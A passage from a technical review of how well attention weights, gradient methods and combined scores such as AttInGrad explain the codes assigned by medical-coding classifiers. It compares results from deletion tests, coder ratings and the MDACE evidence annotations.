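| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention looks excellent when the test deletes words and worse than chance when it replaces them. For Qwen on the same task, the two methods agree almost exactly. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, attention reached the researchers' minimum for positive evidence, a win rate of 55, with one method but not the other. The researchers recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation.

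With deletion, explanations did worse than chance in 18 of the 56 English settings. Fourteen of these used gradients and four used attention. The size of the shortfall varied, with nine of the 18 win rates between 45 and 50 and the lowest at 29.5. In the examples that Basu and Chakraborty examined, gradients highlighted words such as "a" at the start of a sentence but not "gorgeous".

Comparing with random words doesn't fully answer the objection about unfamiliar inputs, even though the random sets are treated the same way. In a small test of GPT-2 on review sentences, attention's win rate was 59.8 when words were deleted but 12.9 when they were replaced with a token for unknown words. The win rate also varied with the prompt. In another test on the same task, it was 72.7 with one prompt and 43.4 with a shorter one.

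The scores in these experiments are averages over every layer and head of a language model, so they provide little direct evidence about label-wise attention. A separate test of BERT is somewhat closer to the coding models. In that test, attention was significantly better than random words for 33 per cent of full film reviews and for none of the texts in four other datasets.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether explanations that agree more with people's choices are more faithful. For three models on the sentence pairs, they measured how much the top 20 per cent of tokens overlapped with the words people had marked, and correlated this overlap with each text's win rate. The correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.03. With about 350 to 500 texts per model, a correlation below 0.14 could easily have gone undetected, and noise in the win rates would push any real correlation towards zero. Still,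 these results don't support using human agreement as a substitute for a deletion test.

### A span test on hospital notes

Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, applied a deletion test to medical coding. Their model represents each code by several terms, including its official description, synonyms and phrases written by a language model, and each term has its own attention over the note. For each code tested, they removed the five-token window with the most attention and measured how far the code's probability fell, then did the same with a random five-token window.

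| Version of the model | Most-attended span | Random span | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.074 |
| Full model, rare codes only | 0.113 | 0.037 | 0.076 |
| Without the added terms | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Without training to match evidence and codes | 0.053 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Without links between codes that occur together | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

The differences between high-attention spans and randomly chosen ones are statistically significant, and removing five tokens from a long note leaves it fairly natural. This is good evidence that high-attention text matters to the prediction more often than randomly chosen text does.

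But a random window is a weak baseline. Most of a discharge summary has nothing to do with any particular code, so a method that merely picked out medical terms might also beat it. The most-attended window for a different code in the same note would be a harder comparison, and would show whether the attention is specific to the code. The test also does not compare attention with gradients or other methods, which might have found spans with a larger effect.

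An average drop of 0.097 also leaves most of the probability of a confident prediction in place. The remaining probability may depend on repeated mentions, other evidence or the offset. The average could come from a small effect on every code or a large effect on a few, and it doesn't show how many codes the classifier would have stopped predicting.

For rare codes, the drop is larger for both highlighted and random spans, and the gap between them is almost the same as for other codes. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman describe the effect as stronger for rare codes, but these predictions may just be more sensitive to the removal of any words. They also take the full model's larger gap as a sign that its components help it select better spans. That is possible, but the gap could also be larger because the full model assigns higher probabilities to begin with, or because it relies on fewer words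 and so loses more when five are removed.

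## How highlights compare with evidence marked by medical coders

To test whether highlighted words would convince a medical coder, which deletion tests cannot show, researchers ask experts to rate the highlights or compare the highlights with evidence that experts marked in advance. Experts who rate highlights can give credit for any good passage, but their ratings cover only the methods in the study. The marked evidence can be used to score any later method, but highlighting a valid passage that the expert skipped counts as an error.

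### Ratings of highlighted snippets

The physician who rated snippets for Mullenbach and colleagues could also grade them as highly informative. The table adds these grades and the fourth method in the comparison, a convolutional network without attention.

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Description search | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
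| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

CAML leads the description search by two on the higher grade, so the two methods are level overall. The researchers left out cases where the search found no match, which made up about 12 per cent of the test data. Counting them as failures would lower the search's 48 to about 42. The last row gives the most direct comparison for attention, because that network otherwise resembles CAML. CAML's lead of ten snippets over it is encouraging, but could be due to chance in such a small test.

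Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, collected far more ratings. Their classifier is a transformer with label-wise attention that builds each label vector from the words of the code's description. They compared its attention weights with the word weights of simple linear models, each trained to imitate the classifier on one code. Six professional coders and two people without coding experience rated 3,813 snippets from each method, without knowing which method had selected a given snippet.

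| Snippets selected by | Raters | Highly informative | Informative | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Professional coders | 34% | 29% | 38% |
| Attention | Lay raters | 43% | 36% | 20% |
| Linear models | Professional coders | 4% | 6% | 91% |
| Linear models | Lay raters | 23% | 35% | 43% |

The professional coders judged 62 per cent of the attention snippets "informative". That is a good result, but the term covered any snippet related to the code's description. The sample also contained only codes that both the classifier and its less accurate linear copies had assigned, and these are probably easier than average.

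Lay raters accepted more than half of the linear models' snippets, while the coders rejected nine in ten, so ratings from untrained people cannot replace those of coders. Even among the snippets selected by attention, the two groups often accepted different ones. Of the snippets that at least one group rated highly informative, both groups gave that rating to 39 per cent, compared with 23 per cent expected from random ratings with the same totals. For the middle grade, the overlap was 18.5 per cent, no better than random.

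In both studies, each method selected four words, and the raters saw those words with five more on either side. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the code is "Dental caries, unspecified" (tooth decay). One method selected "and right heart catheterization", and the relevant words, "dental extractions", appear only in the added context. The other method selected words about abdominal surgery, and the relevant words are again only in the added context. A good rating can therefore mean that the method found the right part of the note, even if it gave the most weight to the wrong words.

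### Marked evidence in MDACE

MDACE, by Cheng and colleagues, was the first public collection of hospital records with evidence marked by professional coders. One team coded the hospital stays in 302 inpatient charts and marked 3,934 spans of text as evidence. A second team did professional-fee coding, which covers payment for the doctors' own work, on 52 of the same patients' charts and marked 5,563 spans.

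The numbers differ so much because the inpatient team marked only enough evidence to justify each code, while the professional-fee team tried to mark all of it. The inpatient team marked about 1.2 spans per code, and the professional-fee team about 3.4. Coders normally mark only enough evidence, but this makes the scoring of highlights harsh. If a note mentions hypertension four times and the coder marked only the first mention, a highlight on the second counts as both a wrong word and a missed one.

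Cheng and colleagues therefore also report position-independent scores, where a highlighted word counts as a match if the coder marked the same word for that code anywhere in the note. This solves the problem of repeated diagnoses. But a word used in the wrong sense can also count as a match, such as "hr" for "hour" when the coder marked "hr" for "heart rate".

The coders did not always agree. Before the main work, two coders on each team marked the same three charts independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for inpatient coding and 0.24 for professional-fee coding, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders then reviewed each other's marks, and a supervisor settled the remaining disputes, which raised the figures to 0.97 and 0.96.

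The high figures show that the coders could agree on what counts as valid evidence, but these figures no longer measure agreement between independent judgements. The first figures are a better guide to how closely any highlight could match one coder working alone. Much of the early disagreement arose because coders marked different mentions of the same condition, and one professional-fee coder lacked experience.

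Cheng and colleagues used the inpatient discharge summaries for the main test and trained each model three times. The table gives the average F1, in per cent, for CAML and for EffectiveCAN, a newer convolutional model with label-wise attention.

| Model and attention | Words, same position | Words, any position | Whole spans, same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, ordinary attention | 21.4 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
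| EffectiveCAN, ordinary attention | 36.2 | 47.7 | 25.3 |
| EffectiveCAN, attention trained on marks | 43.0 | 56.8 | 27.8 |

With ordinary attention, two thirds of the words that EffectiveCAN highlighted were words the coders had marked somewhere in the note. The third row shows the effect of adding a training penalty for attention weights that differ from the coders' marks. Only 181 charts had marks for this purpose, while almost 48,000 notes had only codes, yet the penalty raised F1 by about 7 points. Nearly all the gain came from highlighting more of the marked words, since precision stayed at about 40 per cent.

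The penalty hardly changed the accuracy of the codes, which makes it attractive for software that coders will use. But this also means attention can move towards the experts' marks without making the classifier better at coding. A closer match is therefore weak evidence that the classifier reaches its codes more as a coder would.

CAML's scores varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation of its word score was 12.0 points, against 0.6 for EffectiveCAN, because one of the three CAML runs did much better than the others. The average and standard deviation are consistent with two runs at about 14 per cent and one at about 35, close to EffectiveCAN's score. For whole spans, they are consistent with two runs near zero and one near 21 per cent. A developer who trained CAML only once could conclude that its attention finds the evidence fairly well or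 hardly at all, depending on the random starting values.

Attention also tends to highlight only parts of phrases. Cheng and colleagues examined 50 highlights from the model with trained attention. The model matched 30 of 33 single-word spans exactly but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease". Since a hidden vector can contain information about a whole phrase, the classifier may need to attend to only one of its words. A coder can still use the fragment to find the right place in the text, but it doesn't count as a match when spans are compared exactly.

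Two features of the test probably lower the scores. First, it includes codes that the classifier rejected, and the earlier experiments on diabetes suggest that attention weights mean less in such cases. Second, the coders recoded each chart from scratch and confirmed only 45 per cent of the hospital's original codes, partly because many surgical notes were missing. The classifiers were trained mostly on the hospital's codes, which reflect somewhat different coding habits from those of the coders who marked the evidence.

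### Near matches

Beckh and colleagues counted exact and near matches between the evidence coders marked in MDACE and the words highlighted by modified PLM-ICD models, rather than relying on F1. The comparison covered 586 cases in 61 discharge summaries. They scored words by multiplying attention by gradients, so the results do not describe attention alone.

In about 80 per cent of cases, the better of two models highlighted at least one token that the coders had marked, but few highlights matched exactly. Two of the researchers then read the highlights that shared no token with the coders' evidence and judged that about half still matched it in meaning, often because the same condition appeared elsewhere. That would leave roughly one case in ten without relevant evidence. The two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and did not look at the context, so they could have accepted "hypertension"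 from a sentence that ruled it out.

A long highlight can also easily meet the standard of sharing one token with the coders' evidence, and the models tended to highlight more than the coders had marked, such as "hypertension" in four places. Beckh and colleagues chose each of the two models from ten training runs based on its explanation scores, so a typical run would probably do worse.

Some of the highlighted words that the coders had not marked were drug names, such as "acyclovir" alongside "shingles". A comparison with the coders' marks counts "acyclovir" as an error, even if the classifier relied on it.

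Agreement probably varies between codes as well. In MDACE, the 133 spans for high blood pressure contain 8 different wordings, while the 20 spans for a history of nicotine dependence contain 19. A model can learn the evidence for high blood pressure almost as a list of words.

Beckh and colleagues found the link between short highlights and missed codes by pooling 50 trained models. The length of the coders' own evidence made little difference. In the model with supervised attention, codes without any highlight had an average probability of 0.002, so a short highlight may be a result of a weak prediction rather than its cause. When there was a highlight, the probability was a poor guide to its quality, averaging 0.61 for exact matches, 0.69 for partial matches and 0.47 for highlights with no match.

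These figures leave out codes that the models assigned wrongly, because no coder had marked evidence for them. This is a serious gap, since a coder reviewing suggestions needs the highlight most when the code is wrong, to help them see the mistake easily.

### Testing the same attention weights for faithfulness and plausibility

Li and colleagues tested CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD against both standards. To measure faithfulness, they kept or removed the tokens with the most attention and counted how many of the eight most probable codes for each note were correct. The table gives this precision as a percentage for the full set of codes in MIMIC-IV, a newer collection of hospital records.

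| Text available to the model | CAML | LAAT | PLM-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note | 66.1 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Only the 200 most-attended tokens | 48.4 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| All but the 200 most-attended tokens | 54.8 | 18.7 | 36.3 |
| Only the most-attended tenth | 43.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Only the least-attended tenth | 9.6 | 6.4 | 21.4 |

With only 200 tokens, PLM-ICD lost about 10 per cent of its precision. In a similar test limited to the 50 most common codes, it lost about 24 per cent. The paper's discussion swaps these two figures, but its detailed results support the order given here. Removing the 200 tokens harmed LAAT the most. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's pretraining helps it use the remaining evidence.

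The texts in the last two rows are of equal length, and in all three models the most-attended tenth of tokens preserved far more precision than the least-attended tenth. This is good evidence that the attention ranking matters to the predictions. However, the experiment did not include random tokens, which would have been a stricter comparison than the least-attended ones, and both kinds of shortened note are unlike the notes in the training data.

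To measure plausibility, Li and colleagues built a new collection of 150 discharge summaries. One annotator with a medical degree marked direct mentions of each condition, as well as drugs and other supporting details. A second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 of the notes. The two annotators agreed with an F1 of 53 per cent for words and 32 per cent for whole spans, so even a careful human reader would score far below 100 per cent on this measure.

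The main comparison used 64 of the notes. With a stated cutoff of 200 tokens, position-independent F1 for words was 6.5 per cent for CAML, 7.2 for LAAT and 8.8 for PLM-ICD. Gemini 2 Flash, an earlier Google language model, scored 37.3. Li and colleagues conclude that the attention highlights do not align with human explanations.

Gemini had an easier task because its prompt named the correct code and asked for related spans. It had no access to the three classifiers, so its evidence, like that of the description search, cannot explain their decisions.

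### How the 200-token cutoff limits the score

The choice of 200 tokens makes a high F1 impossible. On average, the annotator marked 35.94 spans of 5.44 tokens for 14.82 codes per note, or about 13 tokens per code. If software highlights 200 tokens for a code and ranks them perfectly, it finds all 13, but the other 187 count as errors. Recall is then 100 per cent and precision 6.6 per cent, which gives

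F1 = 2 × 13.2 / (200 + 13.2) = 12.4 per cent

This calculation assumes 200 tokens per code, which the paper does not state directly but the counts in its appendix confirm. The three models selected between 182,545 and 206,362 tokens across 64 notes, which fits 200 tokens for each of about 16 codes per note. Selecting 200 tokens per note would have given only 12,800. With the actual counts, the highest possible F1 is between 10.5 and 12.8 per cent when positions have to match and roughly 12 to 15 per cent when they do not, so no ranking could have come close to Gemini's 37.3 per cent.

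The published scores are also mislabelled. They match the appendix results for the top 10 per cent of tokens, while the results for 200 tokens are slightly lower, at 5.9, 6.4 and 8.5 per cent. Recall is more informative when 200 tokens are selected. If position is ignored, those tokens included 48 per cent of the marked words for CAML, 54 per cent for LAAT and 56 per cent for PLM-ICD.

The position-sensitive recall reported for PLM-ICD also barely rises as more of a note is highlighted, from 32 per cent for the top tenth to 34 per cent when 90 per cent is highlighted. Highlighting that much should recover about 90 per cent of the marked tokens, even with a poor ranking. The positions of the marks and of the model's tokens evidently often did not match, so the position-independent scores are the safer basis for a comparison.

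Li and colleagues also tried shorter highlights from a PLM-ICD model trained on 5,000 notes, using only the 50 most common codes. With the position-independent results below, we can separate the effect of the cutoff from that of the ranking. The last column is F1 divided by recall, which is the F1 that the same number of words would get if they included every marked word.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
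|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, 200 tokens | 3.1 | 60.5 | 6.0 | 10 |
| PLM-ICD, 100 tokens | 4.7 | 51.2 | 8.7 | 17 |
| PLM-ICD, 50 tokens | 7.0 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 29 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 23.7 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 68 |

Highlighting the top 50 tokens instead of the top 200 doubles F1, even though the ranking stays the same. At 50 tokens, PLM-ICD found nearly as large a share of the marked words as Gemini but highlighted about three times as many words. Even 50 tokens is too many for a code with 13 marked tokens, and a perfect ranking would still score below Gemini if 50 tokens were highlighted.

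But the cutoff explains only part of the difference. Even if every marked word PLM-ICD found was in the top third of its 50-token highlights, so that cutting them to Gemini's length lost none, F1 would rise only to about 28 per cent, still short of Gemini's 31.4. The true figure is probably well below 28, because some of the marked words are likely to rank lower. Gemini's selection therefore matched the annotator better, although the comparison at 200 tokens exaggerates its lead.

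The cutoff may also explain much of the contrast with MDACE, where CAML's ordinary attention had a position-independent F1 of 28.5 per cent. Cheng and colleagues tuned a minimum weight, which can select just one or two words for a code. The notes and the marking rules also differ, so we can't tell from these two results how much of the contrast is due to the cutoff.

When Li and colleagues added examples of the annotator's marks from five notes to Gemini's prompt for I10, F1 rose from 32 to 66 per cent, while recall stayed at 93 to 94 per cent. Gemini had already found nearly all the marked words, and the examples mainly helped it leave out words the annotator would not have marked. Such scores therefore partly measure familiarity with the annotator's habits.

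Training attention to imitate Gemini's spans helped much less. It raised PLM-ICD's F1 at 50 tokens from 12.2 to 13.2 per cent when the model had the full training data, with almost no change in coding accuracy. F1 at 200 tokens did not improve.

### Effects on trust and reliance

A highlight can match an expert's marks without helping anyone work faster or make fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues conclude that their highlights can benefit professional coders, but they measured only ratings. They acknowledge that they did not compare coders' speed or accuracy with and without the system.

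Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested how explanations affect people, but with photographs of birds instead of medical notes. They divided 180 participants among nine groups. One group saw only an image classifier's predictions, five also saw highlighted regions of the images, and three saw other kinds of explanation. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right and which it would get wrong. The researchers counted trust as justified when these judgements were correct.

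The groups with highlights did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Two other kinds of explanation helped. One names concepts that mattered to the prediction, such as stripes for a zebra, and the other shows what change to the image would have led to a different prediction. Participants rated the highlights between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

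In another test, participants saw predictions from three classifiers of different quality and rated how reliable each one was. Highlights again gave no advantage over predictions alone. This result is more worrying for developers, who often use highlights to decide whether a model is sound.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Akula and Zhu call all five highlighting methods attention-based, but none displays a model's attention weights. The methods are gradient-based and similar techniques for images, including LIME. The experiment had about 20 people per group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. The participants had no background in computer vision and had to predict a classifier's mistakes, whereas a medical coder has to find and check a passage in a long record.

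The results give reason not to assume that highlights produce well-founded trust. Beckh and colleagues warn that explanations can lead people to trust a system too much. A study with medical coders would need to include wrongly suggested codes, because a highlight that helps coders accept correct codes faster could also lead them to accept wrong ones.

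## Other ways to score words for a label

An attention weight is a multiplier, so its effect depends on the vector it multiplies. In a transformer, each attention head turns every token's current vector, xⱼ, into a value vector, f(xⱼ), and produces this output for token i:

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore score a token by the length of the vector it adds to the sum:

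score of token j = aᵢⱼ × length of f(xⱼ)

Suppose a full stop has an attention weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.5, while "fever" has a weight of 0.20 and a value vector of length 3. Multiplying weight by length gives scores of 0.30 for the full stop and 0.60 for "fever", so "fever" ranks first even though the full stop has three times the attention weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token, a frequent attention sink, tended to have its largest weights where its value vector was short (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. Large weights on sinks therefore often add little to the output. Rarer words also had longer value vectors (correlation 0.75), whereas attention weights hardly varied with word frequency.

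Finding the lengths takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the value vectors. But a length has no sign, and a long vector may have no effect on a particular label. If the attention layer leads directly to the label's score, as in CAML, the signed contributions are better. Lengths are most useful in lower layers, which have no label to compare with.

### Attention rollout

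Value vectors in the upper layers still contain information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to follow this information back to the input with a method called attention rollout:

1. Average the attention weights over the heads in each layer.
2. Replace each layer's matrix A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix. This accounts for the residual connection, through which a layer adds its output to the token's existing vector.
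3. Multiply the matrices of all layers, from the last to the first.

For label-wise attention, Edin and colleagues then multiply the label's attention weights by the result.

Suppose a label gives "pain" a weight of 0.80 and "no" a weight of 0.20, after two identical transformer layers. In each layer, "pain" has a weight of 0.60 on "no" and 0.40 on itself, while "no" attends only to itself. Step 2 changes the weights for "pain" to 0.30 on "no" and 0.70 on itself. After two layers, rollout traces 51 per cent of the vector at "pain" to "no", so the final scores are 0.61 for "no" and 0.39 for "pain". These scores show that "no" matters, but not that it lowers the label's probability.

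Rollout needs only the attention matrices from one run of the model. A related method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as capacities and finds the largest flow from each word, but its running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

The evidence for rollout is mixed. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and measured the effect. Rollout scores correlated with these effects at 0.71, compared with 0.29 for attention in the last layer. However, attention in the first layer alone reached 0.69. On a model that classifies film reviews, the correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for ordinary attention.

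Rollout performed poorly in medical coding. Edin and colleagues compared its highlights with the evidence marked in MDACE and found an F1 of 3.1 per cent, compared with 36.6 per cent for ordinary attention. Rollout also did much worse in their deletion tests. One likely reason is the equal split in step 2. Over 12 layers, the residual connections alone preserve only 1/4,096 of a token's original share, and the rest passes through averaged attention weights that may cover many tokens.

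Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the other computations within each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden vectors change. In a classifier that uses one summary token for all classes, rollout gives the same scores for every class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out this limitation for image models.

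### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

Gradients cover every step between the input and a chosen label. With xⱼ now standing for a token's vector before the model has read the context, and f for the label's output, gradient times input is

score of token j = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ

The dot product keeps the sign, so a word can count against a label. Edin and colleagues multiply the matching entries but take the length of the resulting vector instead of its sum, which makes all scores positive. Both versions need one forward pass, plus one backward pass per label, so a note with 16 codes needs 16 backward passes.

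A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the current text. Suppose the output is f(x) = min(x, 1), where x is the number of times the text mentions a diagnosis. The output rises from 0 to 1 with the first mention and then stays at 1. With two mentions the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives the diagnosis a score of zero.

Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

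score of entry k = (xₖ − x′ₖ) × average of ∂f/∂xₖ between x′ and x

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 mentions is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the scores of all entries add up to f(x) − f(x′), the whole change in the output. This total can be right even if a user would divide the credit among the entries differently.

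The average requires many gradients. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate it within 5 per cent, and calls the choice of baseline an open question. For text, the baseline may be a row of mask tokens or vectors of zeros, and the choice can change the scores. The points along the line don't correspond to real words, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies here too.

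The method's mathematical justification does not settle these choices. The 2017 paper argued that only Integrated Gradients met certain reasonable conditions, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that, within a class of methods, only Integrated Gradients meets. A developer still has to decide whether those conditions suit the purpose. The original paper also acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between inputs, such as the way "no" changes the meaning of "chest pain".

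In the coding experiments by Edin and colleagues, Integrated Gradients did little better than gradient times input, despite the additional computation. F1 was 31.9 per cent for Integrated Gradients and 31.6 for gradient times input, and the two did about equally well in deletion tests. However, the researchers again took vector lengths, so the scores lost their signs and no longer added up to the change in output. Gradients also did worse than random words in many of the language-model tests by Basu and Chakraborty.

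Another option is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In a simple label-attention classifier, the gradient of the output score is w · hⱼ if the other weights stay fixed, so the product equals the word's contribution, aⱼ(w · hⱼ). Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tested this product by deleting words until the classifier's decision changed. On hospital notes with or without a code for anemia, they had to delete 28 per cent of the words on average when they ranked words by attention weight, but only 10 per cent when they ranked them by the product.

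They then changed the classifier by giving each word in the vocabulary a learned multiplier that does not depend on context. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the share of words fell to 2 per cent. The explanations became shorter, but perhaps only because the new classifier relies on fewer words. The paper's comparison with Integrated Gradients has the same problem, because it applies the two methods to different classifiers.

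### AttInGrad

Edin and colleagues noticed that attention and gradient times input often disagreed about the most important tokens, but seldom made the same mistakes. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies the two:

score of token j for label l = aₗⱼ × length of (xⱼ ⊙ ∂fₗ/∂xⱼ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The invented scores below show how the product can correct both factors.

| Token | Attention weight | Gradient times input | AttInGrad |
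|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| hypertension | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| allergies | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Attention alone ranks the bracket first, and gradient times input ranks "allergies" first. Only "hypertension" scores high on both, so it has by far the largest product of the two scores.

Attention often ranked tokens without letters or digits, such as brackets, highly, even though they made up 32.2 per cent of the MDACE test notes and only 5.8 per cent of the marked evidence. Edin and colleagues suggest that the transformer stores information about the surrounding text in the hidden vectors of these tokens. Nothing in training determines where it stores this information, so the location can change between training runs. Gradient times input is less affected because it starts from the original token, and a bracket itself usually has little influence on a code.

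The researchers tested this explanation by setting the scores of all such tokens to zero. F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 per cent for attention and from 41.5 to 42.4 per cent for AttInGrad, which reduced AttInGrad's lead from 5.0 points to 2.2. Most of its advantage therefore comes from removing punctuation and similar tokens, which a developer could do without gradients. The remaining lead suggests that the product also improves the ranking of real words.

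For the main comparison, Edin and colleagues trained a modified PLM-ICD ten times with each training method and tested it on 61 discharge summaries. The table gives the share of codes without any highlight and the F1 for agreement with the coders' evidence. It also gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency as shares of the original probability, averaged over the top 1 to 100 tokens. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

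| Training | Scores | F1 | No highlight | Compr. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Attention | 36.6% | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary | Gradient times input | 31.6% | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | AttInGrad | 41.5% | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Marked evidence | Attention | 42.2% | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Marked evidence | AttInGrad | 43.0% | 1.2% | 0.86 | 0.34 |

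With ordinary training, AttInGrad beat attention on all four measures. It helped most for codes the model had missed, where F1 rose from 27.7 to 35.7 per cent. Its results also varied less between training runs. Gradient times input had the better sufficiency score, so the best method depends on whether the user wants the words whose removal matters most or the words that can support the code alone.

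The researchers combined AttInGrad with training meant to make the model ignore irrelevant words, and tried three versions:

- Gradient regularisation adds a penalty for large gradients of the training error with respect to the input.
- Adversarial training looks for small changes to the token vectors that increase the error as much as possible, then trains the model on the changed vectors.
- Token masking hides about 90 per cent of each text's input values while trying to preserve the predictions, then trains a copy of the model to give the same predictions with and without them.

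None of the three noticeably changed the accuracy of the codes. Token masking, the version that Edin and colleagues recommend, raised AttInGrad's F1 by only 0.4 points, while single runs typically differed by 3 points or more. Nearly all the improvement in plausibility therefore came from the scoring method.

AttInGrad with token masking came within 0.3 points of the attention of a model trained on marked evidence. The researchers call their approach fully unsupervised, but they used marked notes to choose the highlight threshold. The two methods also perform similarly without that threshold. The top five tokens contained 45.5 per cent of the marked tokens for AttInGrad and 45.3 per cent for the trained attention.

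AttInGrad with token masking scored 0.18 on sufficiency, and the trained attention scored 0.42. These scores come from different classifiers. Edin and colleagues present the difference as an advantage in faithfulness, although they criticise other studies for making such comparisons.

AttInGrad needs less computation than methods that alter the text. Two of those methods, LIME and the similar KernelSHAP, each took around 45 minutes per note on a powerful graphics processor. Edin and colleagues tested these two on only one trained model, where F1 was 36.1 per cent for LIME, 21.5 for KernelSHAP and 39.9 for AttInGrad.

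AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight by its gradient score, can miss evidence when information moves between tokens. If the hidden vector at "and" contains the evidence for a wound infection, "and" may have a high attention weight but a low gradient score, while "wound" has the opposite. Both products can then be low, so neither word is highlighted. Splitting the vector at "and" into features might reveal the evidence. AttInGrad scores are also never negative, so they cannot show evidence against a code.

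### Training attention on marked evidence

Edin and colleagues trained their comparison model with the penalty that Cheng and colleagues had used for MDACE. The training objective is:

total error = coding error + λ × difference between attention and marks

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σⱼ mⱼ ln(mⱼ / aⱼ), where mⱼ is the share of attention that token j should get and aⱼ is the share it gets. If an expert marked the three words "congestive heart failure", each has a target of one third. Equal weights on the three words give a divergence of zero. Putting 0.98 on "congestive" and 0.01 on each of the others gives 1.98.

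This explains why the training produces more complete phrases. In an example from MDACE, ordinary attention highlighted "Congestive", and the trained attention highlighted "Congestive heart failure". The method needs no further computation once the model is trained, but experts have to mark evidence for every code system and every update to it.

For acute kidney failure, ordinary attention highlighted "renal" and "creatinine", a substance doctors measure to check kidney function. The trained attention highlighted "Acute Renal Failure" and "renal failure" instead. A coder would probably prefer the second set, but the classifier might still use the creatinine value. The penalty is lower when attention falls on the marked words, and lower layers can move information about creatinine into those words' hidden vectors.

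Experiments by Edin and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly changes attention rather than the evidence the model uses. The training raised F1 for attention from 36.6 to 42.2 per cent, but F1 for gradient times input only from 31.6 to 32.0 per cent. If the classifier had begun to rely on the words that experts mark, other scoring methods should have improved as well.

Sufficiency worsened for both attention (from 0.29 to 0.42) and gradient times input (from 0.17 to 0.26). The trained classifier may need more of the text to make its predictions, in which case the change is little evidence about the highlights. These results don't prove that the training made attention less faithful, but they aren't evidence that it made attention more faithful either.

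### ExpNet

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses human marks to train a small separate network, ExpNet, which turns the classifier's attention weights into importance scores. The classifier itself stays unchanged. It is BERT, which collects information for its prediction in a special token at the start of the text. For each word piece, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one from the special token to the piece and one from the piece to the special token for each of 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units combines them into a score between zero and one.

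ExpNet is trained on texts in which people or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the words that justify the label. Because most words are unmarked, the training error gives more weight to difficult words. ExpNet highlights every piece with a score above 0.5, or the highest-scoring piece if none does, so it cannot show that a text contains no evidence.

Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the words that people marked.

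| Task | Ordinary attention | Best of 13 other methods | ExpNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.327 | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.353 | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.362 | 0.396 | 0.473 |

ExpNet can transfer to a new task, but part of its lead comes from the highlight threshold. The other methods had to highlight a fixed number of words, 15 for the ungrammatical sentences. Ordinary attention therefore highlighted all the marked words, but only 21 per cent of the words it highlighted were marked. On a ranking measure that needs no threshold, some gradient methods did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the three tasks.

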